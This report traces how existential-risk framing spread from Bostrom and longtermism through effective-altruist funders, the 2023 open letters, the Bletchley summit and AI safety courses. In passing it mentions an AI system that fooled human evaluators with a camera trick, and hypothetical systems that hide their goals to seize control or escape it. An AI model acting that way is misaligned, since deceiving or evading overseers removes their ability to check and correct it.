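# How existential-risk framing shapes public and corporate communication about AI risk

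## Existential risk, longtermism and the first funders of AI safety

Existential-risk framing presents artificial intelligence (AI) above all as a technology that could wipe out humanity or permanently cripple it. Twenty-five years ago a few philosophers and futurists talked this way, and now company executives, campaigners and politicians do. Much of the public agrees. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity. Other people talk mainly about AI's present harms, meaning those it already causes or could soon cause, such as bias, misinformation, job loss and harm to children.

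Only a few people first warned that AI could cause human extinction, and a handful of donors who shared their fear paid for much of the work that brought the warning to a wider public. Critics conclude that this funding explains the message, while supporters reply that the donors funded it because they thought the danger was real.

### What counts as an existential risk

The term "existential risk" owes its standard meaning to Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) grades dangers by scope (how many people they reach), intensity (how badly each person suffers) and probability. Existential risks are global in scope and terminal in intensity, whereas a genocide is local and terminal, and a car theft is personal and endurable. The bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its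 potential". Even a world war does not qualify if it is fought with conventional weapons, because humanity could recover from it.

AI had a modest place in that paper. Bostrom ranked the ways humanity might suddenly go extinct by rough likelihood, and put "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the chance that humanity lives in a computer simulation that someone shuts down. A superintelligence is a machine far more capable than people at nearly everything. Bostrom imagined one that is given a math problem and solves it by turning the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked.

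*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) divides existential risks into four classes: human extinction, permanent stagnation, a badly flawed realisation of humanity's potential, and the later ruin of a future that had begun well. Permanent stagnation covers a world that never comes near the highest attainable level of technology, for example because a stable global regime blocks further change. Bostrom counts artificial minds among the things such technology would make possible. Someone who accepts the definition can therefore see both a badly made AI and a permanent refusal to develop advanced technology as existential risks. This helps explain why many people who fear extinction from AI work at the companies that build it. Public debate rarely uses this wider meaning, and Bostrom had already observed in 2013 that most discussion dealt with extinction alone.

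### Longtermism and the arithmetic of small risks

Bostrom borrows an argument from the philosopher Derek Parfit for why the death of everyone would be so much worse than the death of nearly everyone. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills 100%. He thought most people see the larger gap between peace and the 99% war. He saw it between the two wars, because survivors of the first could rebuild and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years.

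In 2017, the Scottish philosopher William MacAskill coined the word "longtermism" for this concern with the distant future (Steele, 2022, *'Longtermism'*). Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, because so many people may live in it. MacAskill first used the word for a stronger claim, that long-run effects matter most of all. He then softened the definition, partly because he expected the public to accept the milder version more readily.

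The stronger claim is now called strong longtermism. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) define it as the claim that, in the most important decisions people face today, any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good in the far future than in the near future. They take the far future to start about a century from now.

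Their case is easiest to follow in terms of expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. By Bostrom's most cautious figures, a billion people could live on Earth at any one time for a billion years. If each life lasts about a century, the future could hold 10¹⁶ lives. Reducing the probability of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would then have an expected gain of 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸, or a hundred million lives.

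Greaves and MacAskill compare what $100 achieves when spent on preventing malaria and on reducing AI risk. Insecticide-treated bednets save a life for about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives. For AI, they suppose a 0.1% chance of catastrophe over the coming century, and that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would lower that chance by a hundredth, to 0.099%. This is a reduction of one in 100,000, or one in a trillion for each $100. The value of that reduction depends on how many people are counted.

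| People included in the sum | Expected lives saved per $100 of AI safety spending |
|---|---|
| The 8 billion or so now alive | 0.008 |
| 100 trillion future people (10¹⁴) | 100 |
| A billion billion future people (10¹⁸) | 1 million |
| A trillion trillion future people (10²⁴) | 1 trillion |

The lower three rows are Greaves and MacAskill's own. The first row applies the same arithmetic only to living people, assuming the catastrophe would happen within their lifetimes, and finds that bednets do about three times as much good as AI safety. When even the smallest of the three future populations is included, AI safety does 4,000 times as much good as bednets.

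The inputs to this calculation are less certain than the arithmetic. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that no hard quantitative evidence exists on how much good AI safety spending does. Their 0.1% is deliberately low beside the 1–10% that they report as typical of expert judgement, but the one-in-a-hundred figure is their own estimate. They have firmer numbers for asteroids and pandemics. If the future holds 100 trillion people, their most cautious assumption, $100 of further asteroid detection saves 0.00003 lives and $100 of pandemic preparation saves 0.02, both fewer than the same money saves through bednets. On that assumption, the argument relies on AI, where the evidence on cost is weakest. They also concede that the argument may depend on a controversial treatment of very small probabilities. Bostrom called his principle of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe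 a rule of thumb, and allowed that other moral ends exist.

Someone who cares only about people now alive can still rank AI safety above bednets if the chance of catastrophe is more than about 0.3%, with the other assumptions unchanged. Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, estimates the existential risk from AI at 10% over a century. At that level, the figure in the first row of the table would be 0.8 lives, about thirty times the figure for bednets. For such a person, the choice depends on how likely the catastrophe is and whether money can prevent it, and the moral status of future generations hardly matters.

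Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply this argument to governments. They combine Ord's 10% for AI with his 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war, and calculate that an American has about a 1% chance of dying in one of these catastrophes in the next decade, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would then justify much more prevention even if future generations did not matter. AI accounts for more than half of the combined risk, and they admit that the AI estimates are the most speculative.

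They also think the longtermist argument goes too far for a democracy, because a government that followed it would impose extreme burdens on living people for minuscule reductions in risk. They advise longtermists to commit, in politics, to policy based on cost-benefit analysis. Campaigners who take that advice will talk about deaths among people alive today. A public warning about extinction is therefore poor evidence of what its author believes about the far future.

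### From futurists to donors and companies

Bostrom presented the material in his 2002 paper to futurists at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a group best known for its interest in nanotechnology. In the institute's *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, he invited comments and wondered whether the draft could become a white paper for the group. In 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, co-founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In 2009 he started LessWrong, a site where readers argued about reasoning, probability and the dangers of superintelligence.

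Effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good, took shape at about the same time. Nolan and Forlini date it to 2009, when Ord and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities. Its founders wanted to know how much good each dollar did. Comparing bednets with AI safety raises the same question but also counts future people, and part of the movement came to rank AI first. 80,000 Hours, the movement's best-known career-advice group, told readers in *The case for reducing existential risks* that civilisation's first priority should be to survive.

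Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, insisted to the news agency AFP that EA is still about more than AI (eNCA, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, 2026). He pointed out that global health and development has for years received much more money than AI. Robinson was defending the movement against hostile attention at the time.

Some future founders of AI companies voiced worries about AI early on. Greaves and MacAskill's list of people who did so includes Shane Legg in 2008, two years before he co-founded DeepMind, Elon Musk in 2014, and Sam Altman in 2015, the year he and Musk helped start OpenAI. Many of EA's followers later took jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to Nolan and Forlini, hope for AI drew them as well as fear of it, and many went into AI safety, the work of making advanced systems follow human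 instructions and values. AFP describes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as a key figure in the movement's early days who now keeps his distance from it.

Longtermism made headlines in August 2022, when MacAskill published a book on it that Musk endorsed. That November, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been the public face of EA, and a court later convicted him of fraud. OpenAI released ChatGPT the month FTX collapsed, so EA's reputation was at a low point just as the wider public took an interest in AI risk.

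By then three funders had been paying for AI safety work for some years, on a scale that critics and defenders of the field still argue over. The largest is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, which mainly spends the fortune of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It began as a partnership between the couple's foundation and GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Coefficient Giving (2025) takes credit for having "jumpstarted" the field of AI safety from 2015. That is its own assessment, though Greaves and MacAskill, writing in 2021, knew of no other major foundation with AI risk as a key focus. They were not quite outsiders, since Open Philanthropy had given grants to the Oxford institute that published their paper. It had also funded 80,000 Hours.

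The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns and gives grants, was founded in 2014. According to the institute's *Finances*, Musk provided the seed money for its first grants to academic researchers in AI safety, and the programmer Vitalik Buterin made a very large gift in 2021. The institute refuses donations from big technology companies.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund calls itself a "virtual fund": it collects applications, has assessors rate them and recommends grants to donors. It started in 2019 with money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Tallinn and Moskovitz jointly funded many of the grants in its main 2026 round, so Moskovitz's money now reaches the field through two of these three funders.

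### Framing

Framing means choosing which aspects of an issue to stress. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, identified four functions of a frame: to define a problem, name its causes, judge it morally and propose remedies. A single text need not do all four. In Entman's example, American journalists during the cold war presented foreign civil wars as a problem, blamed communist rebels, condemned atheistic aggression and endorsed American support for the other side.

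Entman thought that what a message leaves out matters as much as what it includes. He cited an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described a disease that would kill 600 people and offered two programmes against it. Of the participants told that the safer programme would save 200 people, 72% chose it, compared with 22% of those told that 400 people would die, which is the same outcome. As Entman warned, real audiences are less predictable, because people bring their own beliefs to what they read.

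The four functions show how far two honest accounts of one AI topic can diverge. Take deception by AI systems. Shulman and Thornley mention a system that used a camera trick to make human evaluators believe that a robot hand was completing its task. Writers could build either of these accounts on behaviour of that kind:

| Function | Told as an extinction risk | Told as a present harm |
|---|---|---|
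| Problem | A future system could hide its real goal until it is strong enough to take control | Chatbots give people false but pleasing answers about health, money or voting |
| Cause | Training that rewards the appearance of success, and a race between companies and nations | Firms that release products before testing them properly |
| Judgement | Developers are gambling with everyone's lives | Firms profit while their customers bear the damage |
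| Remedy | Research on controlling AI, and limits on training more powerful systems | Legal liability, audits and consumer protection |

Both accounts can be true, and independent testing before release would help with either problem. But someone who has read only one account is unlikely to think of some remedies, such as a consumer-protection agency if they have read only about extinction, or an international treaty if they have read only the other account. This worry about omission led to the distraction hypothesis, the claim that talk of extinction draws attention or resources away from present harms. Researchers have since tested this hypothesis on audiences.

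Following the sociologist William Gamson, Entman also argued that a frame gains great power once it is tied to a familiar term, because speakers who use another term risk losing credibility or not being understood. "Existential risk" has become such a term, and so has "doomer", a hostile label for people who think AI may well cause human extinction.

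## The 2023 open letters on extinction

The warning about extinction reached front pages in the spring of 2023 through two open letters. In the first, the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful models for six months. The second, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, was a single sentence with no specific request. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the second letter but not the first. Within five months, the president of the European Commission and the British prime minister had both quoted it in speeches.

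### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released eight days earlier. The institute did not ask for a halt to AI development in general. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, with a government moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Labs and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety rules, which outside auditors would check. The institute also asked for new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, watermarks on AI-generated media, liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research.

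The word "extinction" does not appear in the letter, and "existential" appears only in the titles of works in the footnotes. The main text instead contains four questions: whether to let machines flood information channels with propaganda, to automate away all the jobs, to build nonhuman minds that might replace people, and to risk losing control of civilisation. Someone worried about misinformation could therefore sign the letter as readily as someone worried about superintelligence.

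Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the pause letter after consulting the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI nonprofits, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Other signatories learned of the letter only when the institute asked them to sign. Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak were among the first of them, Fortune (2023) reported. The list was unreliable at first because someone leaked the letter on social media and pranksters added names. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* mentions fake signatures for China's president, Xi Jinping, and for Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. The institute then began to verify signatures, and its page now shows 31,810.

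Musk's signature drew attention to his funding of the Future of Life Institute. Reuters at first called the Musk Foundation the institute's primary donor, then corrected this to "a major donor". The foundation gave about €3.5 million in 2021. Vitalik Buterin gave far more that year, $665.8 million in cryptocurrency according to InfluenceWatch, a conservative watchdog's website. The institute reportedly converted about $500 million of it into cash. InfluenceWatch puts the institute's 2023 income at only $624,714, so Buterin's gift covered most of its spending in the year of the letter. The institute calls the gift unconditional and says that Buterin has no role in its decisions. Buterin has since distanced himself from the institute's lobbying, according to MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin explains $500M SHIB donation, distances himself from AI safety lobbying* (2026). Another donor, Jaan Tallinn,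 does help decide the institute's positions, as a member of its five-person board.

### What the signatures meant

For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, emailed 143 early signatories of the letter calling for a six-month pause to ask why they had signed. They received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. Almost none had much hope of a pause, and a large majority did not share the letter's more apocalyptic fears. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line". The signatories' own worries included misinformation, people's emotional attachment to chatbots, lost jobs and the concentration of power. They signed to make developers, regulators and the public pay attention, and some thought the letter would give companies an excuse to be cautious.

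The sample was small, and the people who replied may have differed from those who did not. Struckman and Kupiec also wrote the paper for a course. Even so, the paper is good evidence that many signatories did not expect extinction, and journalists who treated the signatures as a count of people who did were mistaken.

### Objections to the letter and the replies

Some of the sharpest criticism came from researchers whose work the letter cited as support. Its first footnote lists a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots". In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They objected above all to the phrase "powerful digital minds", arguing that such language leads people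 to trust chatbots too much and to blame the software for harms that its makers should answer for. They also rejected the letter's suggestion that society must "adapt" to AI, since companies choose what to build and laws can constrain that choice. They wanted firms to disclose their training data and model designs, and wanted the workers and artists AI already affects to have a say.

They also objected to who had written the letter, calling the institute a longtermist organisation and longtermism a dangerous ideology that ignores actual harms. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, told Reuters that the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters and that it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4".

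The institute replied that the amount of computation used in training is a good proxy for a system's power, so a pause could apply above some threshold. It called bias, misinformation and damage to workers "deeply concerning", pointed to its support for the European Union's AI Act, and said no one had to choose between the two sets of problems. Its president, the physicist Max Tegmark, said in the Reuters article *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that citing a paper meant only that its authors supported the sentence citing it. Some people suspected Musk, who had left OpenAI on poor terms, of trying to slow a competitor, but Tegmark said Musk had no part in drafting the letter.

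Gebru and colleagues were wrong to claim that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, because its first question is about propaganda and it asks for liability rules. But the letter does not mention bias, the unpaid use of artists' work or the people who filter disturbing material for AI companies. In response to criticism of the phrase "digital minds", the institute defended its forecast that very capable systems may come soon, which does not answer the complaint about who gets the blame.

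Shiri Dori-Hacohen, another researcher cited in the letter, objected that its view of existential risk was too narrow, as well as neglecting other kinds of risk. Her paper argued that existing AI could already worsen existential threats such as nuclear war and climate change by influencing people's decisions. "AI does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks," she told Reuters.

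### One sentence

The Center for AI Safety, under its director, Dan Hendrycks, organised the second letter, the *Statement on AI Risk*, and released it on 30 May 2023. The statement reads in full: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher then at the University of Cambridge, later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he had initiated the letter.

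Most of the center's known funding came from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* records a grant of $5.16 million that November. Another $4.03 million followed in April 2023, the month before the statement, and Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)* includes advocacy in its description of the center's work. Both grants were for general support, not for the statement in particular. Within months of the statement, Open Philanthropy was winding down its support with an "exit grant" of $1.87 million, enough for about another year.

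More than 350 people had signed the second text by the day of its release. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared a Turing Award, computing's highest prize, also signed. LeCun, the third winner, did not, and neither did Meta's leaders. Comparing the two texts using Entman's four functions of a frame helps explain why the second attracted company heads.

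| Function | Pause letter, March 2023 | One-sentence statement, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Propaganda, lost jobs, loss of control | Human extinction |
| Cause | A race between labs to build systems they do not understand | AI, with no further explanation |
| Judgement | Unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions | As urgent as pandemics and nuclear war |
| Remedy | A pause, then audits, regulators and liability | "Mitigating" the risk, by any means |

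The statement was deliberately short, at 22 words. Hendrycks told the *New York Times* that a long menu of interventions "dilutes the message" (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*). He wanted to unite people who disagreed about which dangers were most likely and what to do about them. A signatory could expect terrorists to misuse AI or expect a machine to escape control, and could favour a ban, licensing or more research. Altman, who signed, and Krueger could both endorse the statement despite proposing different policies. Altman wanted government licences and an international agency like the one for nuclear energy, while his company went on building larger models. Krueger told the Canadian committee that governments could stop the race by getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them.

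The center also wanted the list of names to create "common knowledge", meaning that each worried expert would learn that many others were worried and that everyone could now see it. Krueger recalled that extinction had been a taboo subject and that researchers feared raising it would hurt their careers. The center approached a few famous scientists, including Hinton, who had just left Google so that he could speak freely, and employees at the AI labs signed after them. Hendrycks described the result as a "coming-out".

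Signing the one-sentence statement is better evidence of concern about extinction than signing the pause letter, because the statement is almost entirely about extinction. A signature does not show how probable the signatory thought extinction was. Krueger (2026) has since strengthened his own wording, calling the risk "an overriding priority" where the statement had "a global priority".

### The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war

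Comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war gave readers a sense of the size of the danger without an estimate of its probability. People also expect governments to handle pandemics and nuclear war, often through treaties and international bodies. Hendrycks drew on this in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), saying that the world had cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war and that COVID-19 had shown the harm of preparing late. The comparison gave specialists in those fields, including the former UN disarmament chief Angela Kane, a reason to sign. Climate campaigners could draw a similar lesson from their own cause. Bill McKibben, who had written about global warming since the 1980s, told Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press that people had already ignored early warnings once.

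But the analogy with nuclear weapons and viruses is loose. Both have killed people in ways that experts understand, while researchers who warned of AI disasters sometimes did not explain how they would happen, as Roose observed. Hendrycks acknowledged that no one was saying existing chatbots posed such a danger, and compared himself to the physicists who urged caution in the 1930s, before anyone had built the bomb.

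The comparison also changed as people repeated it. The statement lists AI *alongside* nuclear war as a priority, which does not mean that the two risks are equally large. But the center's own press release was headlined "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". Five months later, The Independent's *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics* (2023) attributed the claim in its title to the British prime minister, who had only read out the statement.

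Some critics complained that such warnings from AI makers advertised their products and distracted from present harms. A June 2023 editorial in *Nature* similarly dismissed talk of existential risk as fearmongering. The philosopher Huw Price, who co-founded a Cambridge centre on existential risk with Tallinn, thought the editors had neglected a basic rule of risk management. *Big bang, low bar* (Price 2024) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. Price offered commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident per ten million flights as a crude upper limit for a risk to the whole species. Dismissing the worry therefore requires much stronger evidence than investigating it does.

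Price's rule justifies investigating the danger but does not establish how large the danger is or how much public attention it should get. Price himself wanted regulators to deal with short-term and long-term risks together.

### From the statement to Bletchley

On 13 September 2023 von der Leyen (2023), the president of the European Commission, quoted the full one-sentence statement on extinction risk to the European Parliament. She urged members to adopt the AI Act as soon as possible and proposed a global scientific panel on AI modelled on the one for climate change. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, also quoted the statement in a London speech on 26 October (Sunak, 2023). He listed weapons, terrorism and cyber-attacks first, put loss of control among "the most unlikely but extreme cases", and told people not to lose sleep over it. But he said leaders had a responsibility to act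 because so many of the biggest developers, whose heads had signed the statement, had given such a warning.

The one-sentence statement proposed no remedy, so it could support different policies. Von der Leyen used it to speed up a law, while Sunak said that Britain would not "rush to regulate" and would build up the state's ability to test AI models.

Sunak announced what he called the world's first AI Safety Institute, to examine risks ranging from bias and misinformation to the most extreme. The following week he hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The declaration also mentioned bias and privacy. It did not use the word "extinction", so it was milder than the sentence Sunak had quoted. Bengio, who had signed both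 letters, went on to chair a scientific report on AI safety commissioned at the summit.

The statement did not cause all of this. The Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, and Britain had announced its £100 million AI taskforce, the forerunner of the institute, in April 2023. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had met President Biden before they signed. The statement gave politicians a short text, signed by famous people, that they could quote to justify new plans as well as those they were already making.

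In February 2025 a new British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced that it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on freedom of speech or on bias, a present harm that its remit had covered. In the new framing, the main cause of harm was a criminal or hostile state using AI, and the remedy was closer work with defence and law-enforcement agencies. The institute continued its research on keeping advanced systems under human control, so its remit still included the more extreme dangers, under a less alarming name.

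### Measuring the effect

The pause letter failed in its direct aim, since no leading lab stopped training. The Future of Life Institute tried again in October 2025 with a much shorter text, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon both signed, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025). The new text was brief, like the 2023 statement, but still made a demand, and it has since collected 134,015 signatures.

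The letters' effect on public opinion is harder to measure. The Center for AI Safety's press release cited a poll, taken before the statement, in which 61% of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that concern about losing control of AI has stayed near 60% in polls since, and the 2026 Politico poll gave a similar figure. These polls give no sign of a large rise after the letters, but they used different questions in different countries, so they could miss small changes.

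News coverage is also hard to interpret. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, cite a 2023 study of British headlines by Roe and Perkins for the view that alarmist coverage of AI often includes existential themes. But the release of GPT-4, the pause letter, Hinton's departure from Google and the statement all came within three months, so even a clear rise in such headlines that spring would not show which of them caused it.

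Trippenbach and colleagues also found that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite both letters and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. They conclude that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public, and that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead. Two of the four work for the Seismic Foundation, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes as a group of marketing veterans now focused on AI safety. They share the fear of extinction but have a professional interest in a new style of campaign.

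The search data suggest that the letters created no lasting public curiosity about the subject under that name. But people can also worry about a subject without searching for it, or search for other terms, such as "Geoffrey Hinton" or "will AI kill us".

Search volume is a poor measure of influence on policy. The European Union finished and adopted the AI Act, a major law, in 2024, while searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves note that elites and institutions largely decide the outcome when an issue has low salience, meaning that people rank it low among important problems. The Center for AI Safety had addressed its sentence to such elites, and two of the most powerful politicians in Europe repeated it word for word.

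## Courses and training on AI safety for students, professionals and companies

Courses on AI safety take 25 hours or more and enroll mostly people who are not well known, whereas the 2023 letters required only a signature from well-known people. Some graduates go on to work at AI companies, research institutes and government bodies. The largest courses are free because donors fund them as field-building, which means paying for courses, fellowships, groups and jobs so that more people work on a problem.

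### From a Cambridge group to BlueDot Impact

EA Cambridge, a local effective-altruism group in England, started a course on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Many groups have since reused the course. According to *AGI safety fundamentals curriculum and application*, a post from late 2021, the latest round had about 150 participants and 25 facilitators around the world. Groups of four to six met with a facilitator for 90 minutes a week to discuss set readings. For the next round, the organisers offered facilitators $1,000 for eight weeks at two to three hours a week, or roughly $40 to $60 an hour.

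The course grew into BlueDot Impact, a London nonprofit founded in 2022, which now also teaches AI governance and biosecurity. It has raised $35 million, though its description of itself does not name the donors. BlueDot Impact's *Course portfolio vision* put the number of people trained at about 5,000 in 2025, and the organisation now claims 12,000.

Its syllabuses reach more people than that. In 2023 the Centre for Effective Altruism was giving local group organisers the original syllabus, along with a version for groups that prefer to read during the session. Landes (2026), in *Running Versions of BlueDot Impact's Courses (2026)*, tells organisers that they can start teaching with BlueDot's current materials right away, largely without permission. One adaptation, *AGI Strategy for Leaders in Government*, offers to help civic leaders turn "existential and strategic risks" into policy that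 fits a municipal budget. A few people's choice of readings can therefore shape what students and officials in many places first learn about AI safety.

### What the syllabuses cover

Comparing two current syllabuses with the one from 2021 gives an idea of how much time goes to catastrophe and how much to present harms. The first is BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy*, as it stood in September 2026, the course where most of its participants start. The second is *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), a summer reading group run by MIT AI Alignment (MAIA), a student organisation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The table sorts units by their titles and short descriptions, so it could miss a reading on bias in a unit about another topic.

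| Syllabus | Units | How AI could escape control or cause catastrophe | How to prevent that | Present harms | Background, careers and projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Safety Fundamentals, late 2021 | 9 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| MAIA, summer 2026 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| AGI Strategy, September 2026 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

None of the three has a unit on bias, misinformation, job loss or harm to children. BlueDot's unit on harm has lessons on loss of control, authoritarianism and biological misuse. MAIA's unit covers power-seeking AI, bioterrorism, cyberwarfare and "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose influence as AI takes over what they do.

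Some of the technical material applies to both kinds of harm. MAIA has a session on outer alignment, the problem of specifying what a system should aim for. A system that learns a flawed version of what its makers want may one day be dangerous, and the same fault already produces chatbots that flatter their users. MAIA's governance session includes tort law, which people use to claim compensation for damage they have suffered.

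A course about AGI can reasonably leave out bias, provided that applicants know it does. BlueDot Impact is clear about the scope of its *Frontier AI Governance* course. When asked whether the course teaches "corporate AI governance or AI ethics", it answers that the focus is advanced AI and AGI. The title "AI Safety Fundamentals" is less clear, because it suggests that the course covers the basics of the whole subject. A student who knew only that syllabus could conclude that present harms are not part of AI safety, which is the kind of effect Entman meant when he warned about what a frame leaves out.

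Between 2021 and 2026, the courses changed which catastrophes and remedies they discuss more than how much attention they give to present harms. The 2021 course was largely about engineering, with three weeks on technical methods, such as training AI on human feedback, and one on governance. Its core readings included a chapter of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and a summary of a forecast that it would probably be feasible within four decades to train AI systems as large as human brains to do highly impactful tasks. The current BlueDot Impact course page quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic as saying that AI could surpass nearly everyone at nearly everything "shortly after 2027". The course now opens with the race to build AGI, covers whether to slow it, and ends with each participant making a plan to contribute.

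BlueDot Impact is still changing the list of dangers in its course outline. In March 2026 the outline let participants choose among power concentration, gradual disempowerment, pandemics and the collapse of critical infrastructure. By September no lesson title mentioned infrastructure, and loss of control had its own lesson. BlueDot had undertaken an earlier redesign after OpenAI announced o3, a model that did unexpectedly well at mathematics and coding, in December 2024. It interviewed more than 50 experts and planned courses around five layers of defence, from preventing the training of dangerous models to helping society adapt to AGI. The last layer includes economic reform, so the plan partly covers AI's effects on work. But the experts all came from the AI safety community, and people who study present harms might have suggested other layers.

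The 2021 syllabus also included the donors' own writing. Three core readings came from staff of Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving: the summary of the forecast, a report on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk, and an account of the funder's grants for AI governance. Students therefore learned about the problem and its likely timing partly from the field's largest donor. The readings were substantial and there were few alternatives in 2021, so their inclusion is not evidence that the donor dictated the course. But newcomers who wanted an independent view of the donor's reasoning had to look elsewhere.

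### Textbooks, research programmes and career advice

The Center for AI Safety, which organised the one-sentence statement, offers a free online course based on its own textbook. The textbook opens with catastrophic risks, but the projects students do in the last four weeks of the course are more varied. The center's list of *Featured Projects* for 2025 includes a method for detecting when someone has hijacked a group of AI agents, a guide to how far to trust benchmark scores, and a proposal to help insiders at AI companies make AI safer. One student wrote about the "stochastic parrot" debate, named after the paper by Gebru, Bender and their colleagues, and none of these four projects mentions extinction in its title.

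Published research shows a similar gap between the motive and the daily work. *Whose Safety?* (2026) examined 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025 and assigned 72% of them to three topics: interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and training models to behave as intended. Catastrophic risks were almost absent. The count probably understates how much the field writes about catastrophe, because it covers peer-reviewed papers and much of this community's work appears on forums and company websites. The paper's main complaint is that safety researchers neglect people whom AI harms now. It found that about 1% of the safety papers studied people and 0.4% audited a system.

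Those who want to do such research full-time can apply to programmes like MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced mentors. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, according to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the donor-funded newsletter Transformer. Other fellowships place people in government or news organisations.

Some of the applicants come through career advice. In *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, Hilton introduced an 80,000 Hours guide to existential risk from AI as the group's longest and most in-depth problem profile. Hilton wrote it for readers who had spent some time on the site but knew little about effective altruism. Such a reader could go from the guide to a BlueDot course, then to a research programme, and then to a job at 80,000 Hours, which BlueDot lists among its alumni's employers.

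### How the community forms its beliefs

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues, 2024), a study in the journal *First Monday*, describes a path of this kind. It opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* and follows online debates about the future of humanity. The student decides to work on reducing AI risk and takes a job at a company building language models, while still reading the safety papers that people post on the same forums.

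Ahmed and colleagues argue that effective altruists, longtermists and students of existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Their qualitative study looks at four areas: forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They think these reinforce one another. For example, a forecast that AGI will come soon makes safety research look urgent, forums circulate the research, and prizes reward people for doing more of it. Members then take the ideas into companies, universities and policy organisations.

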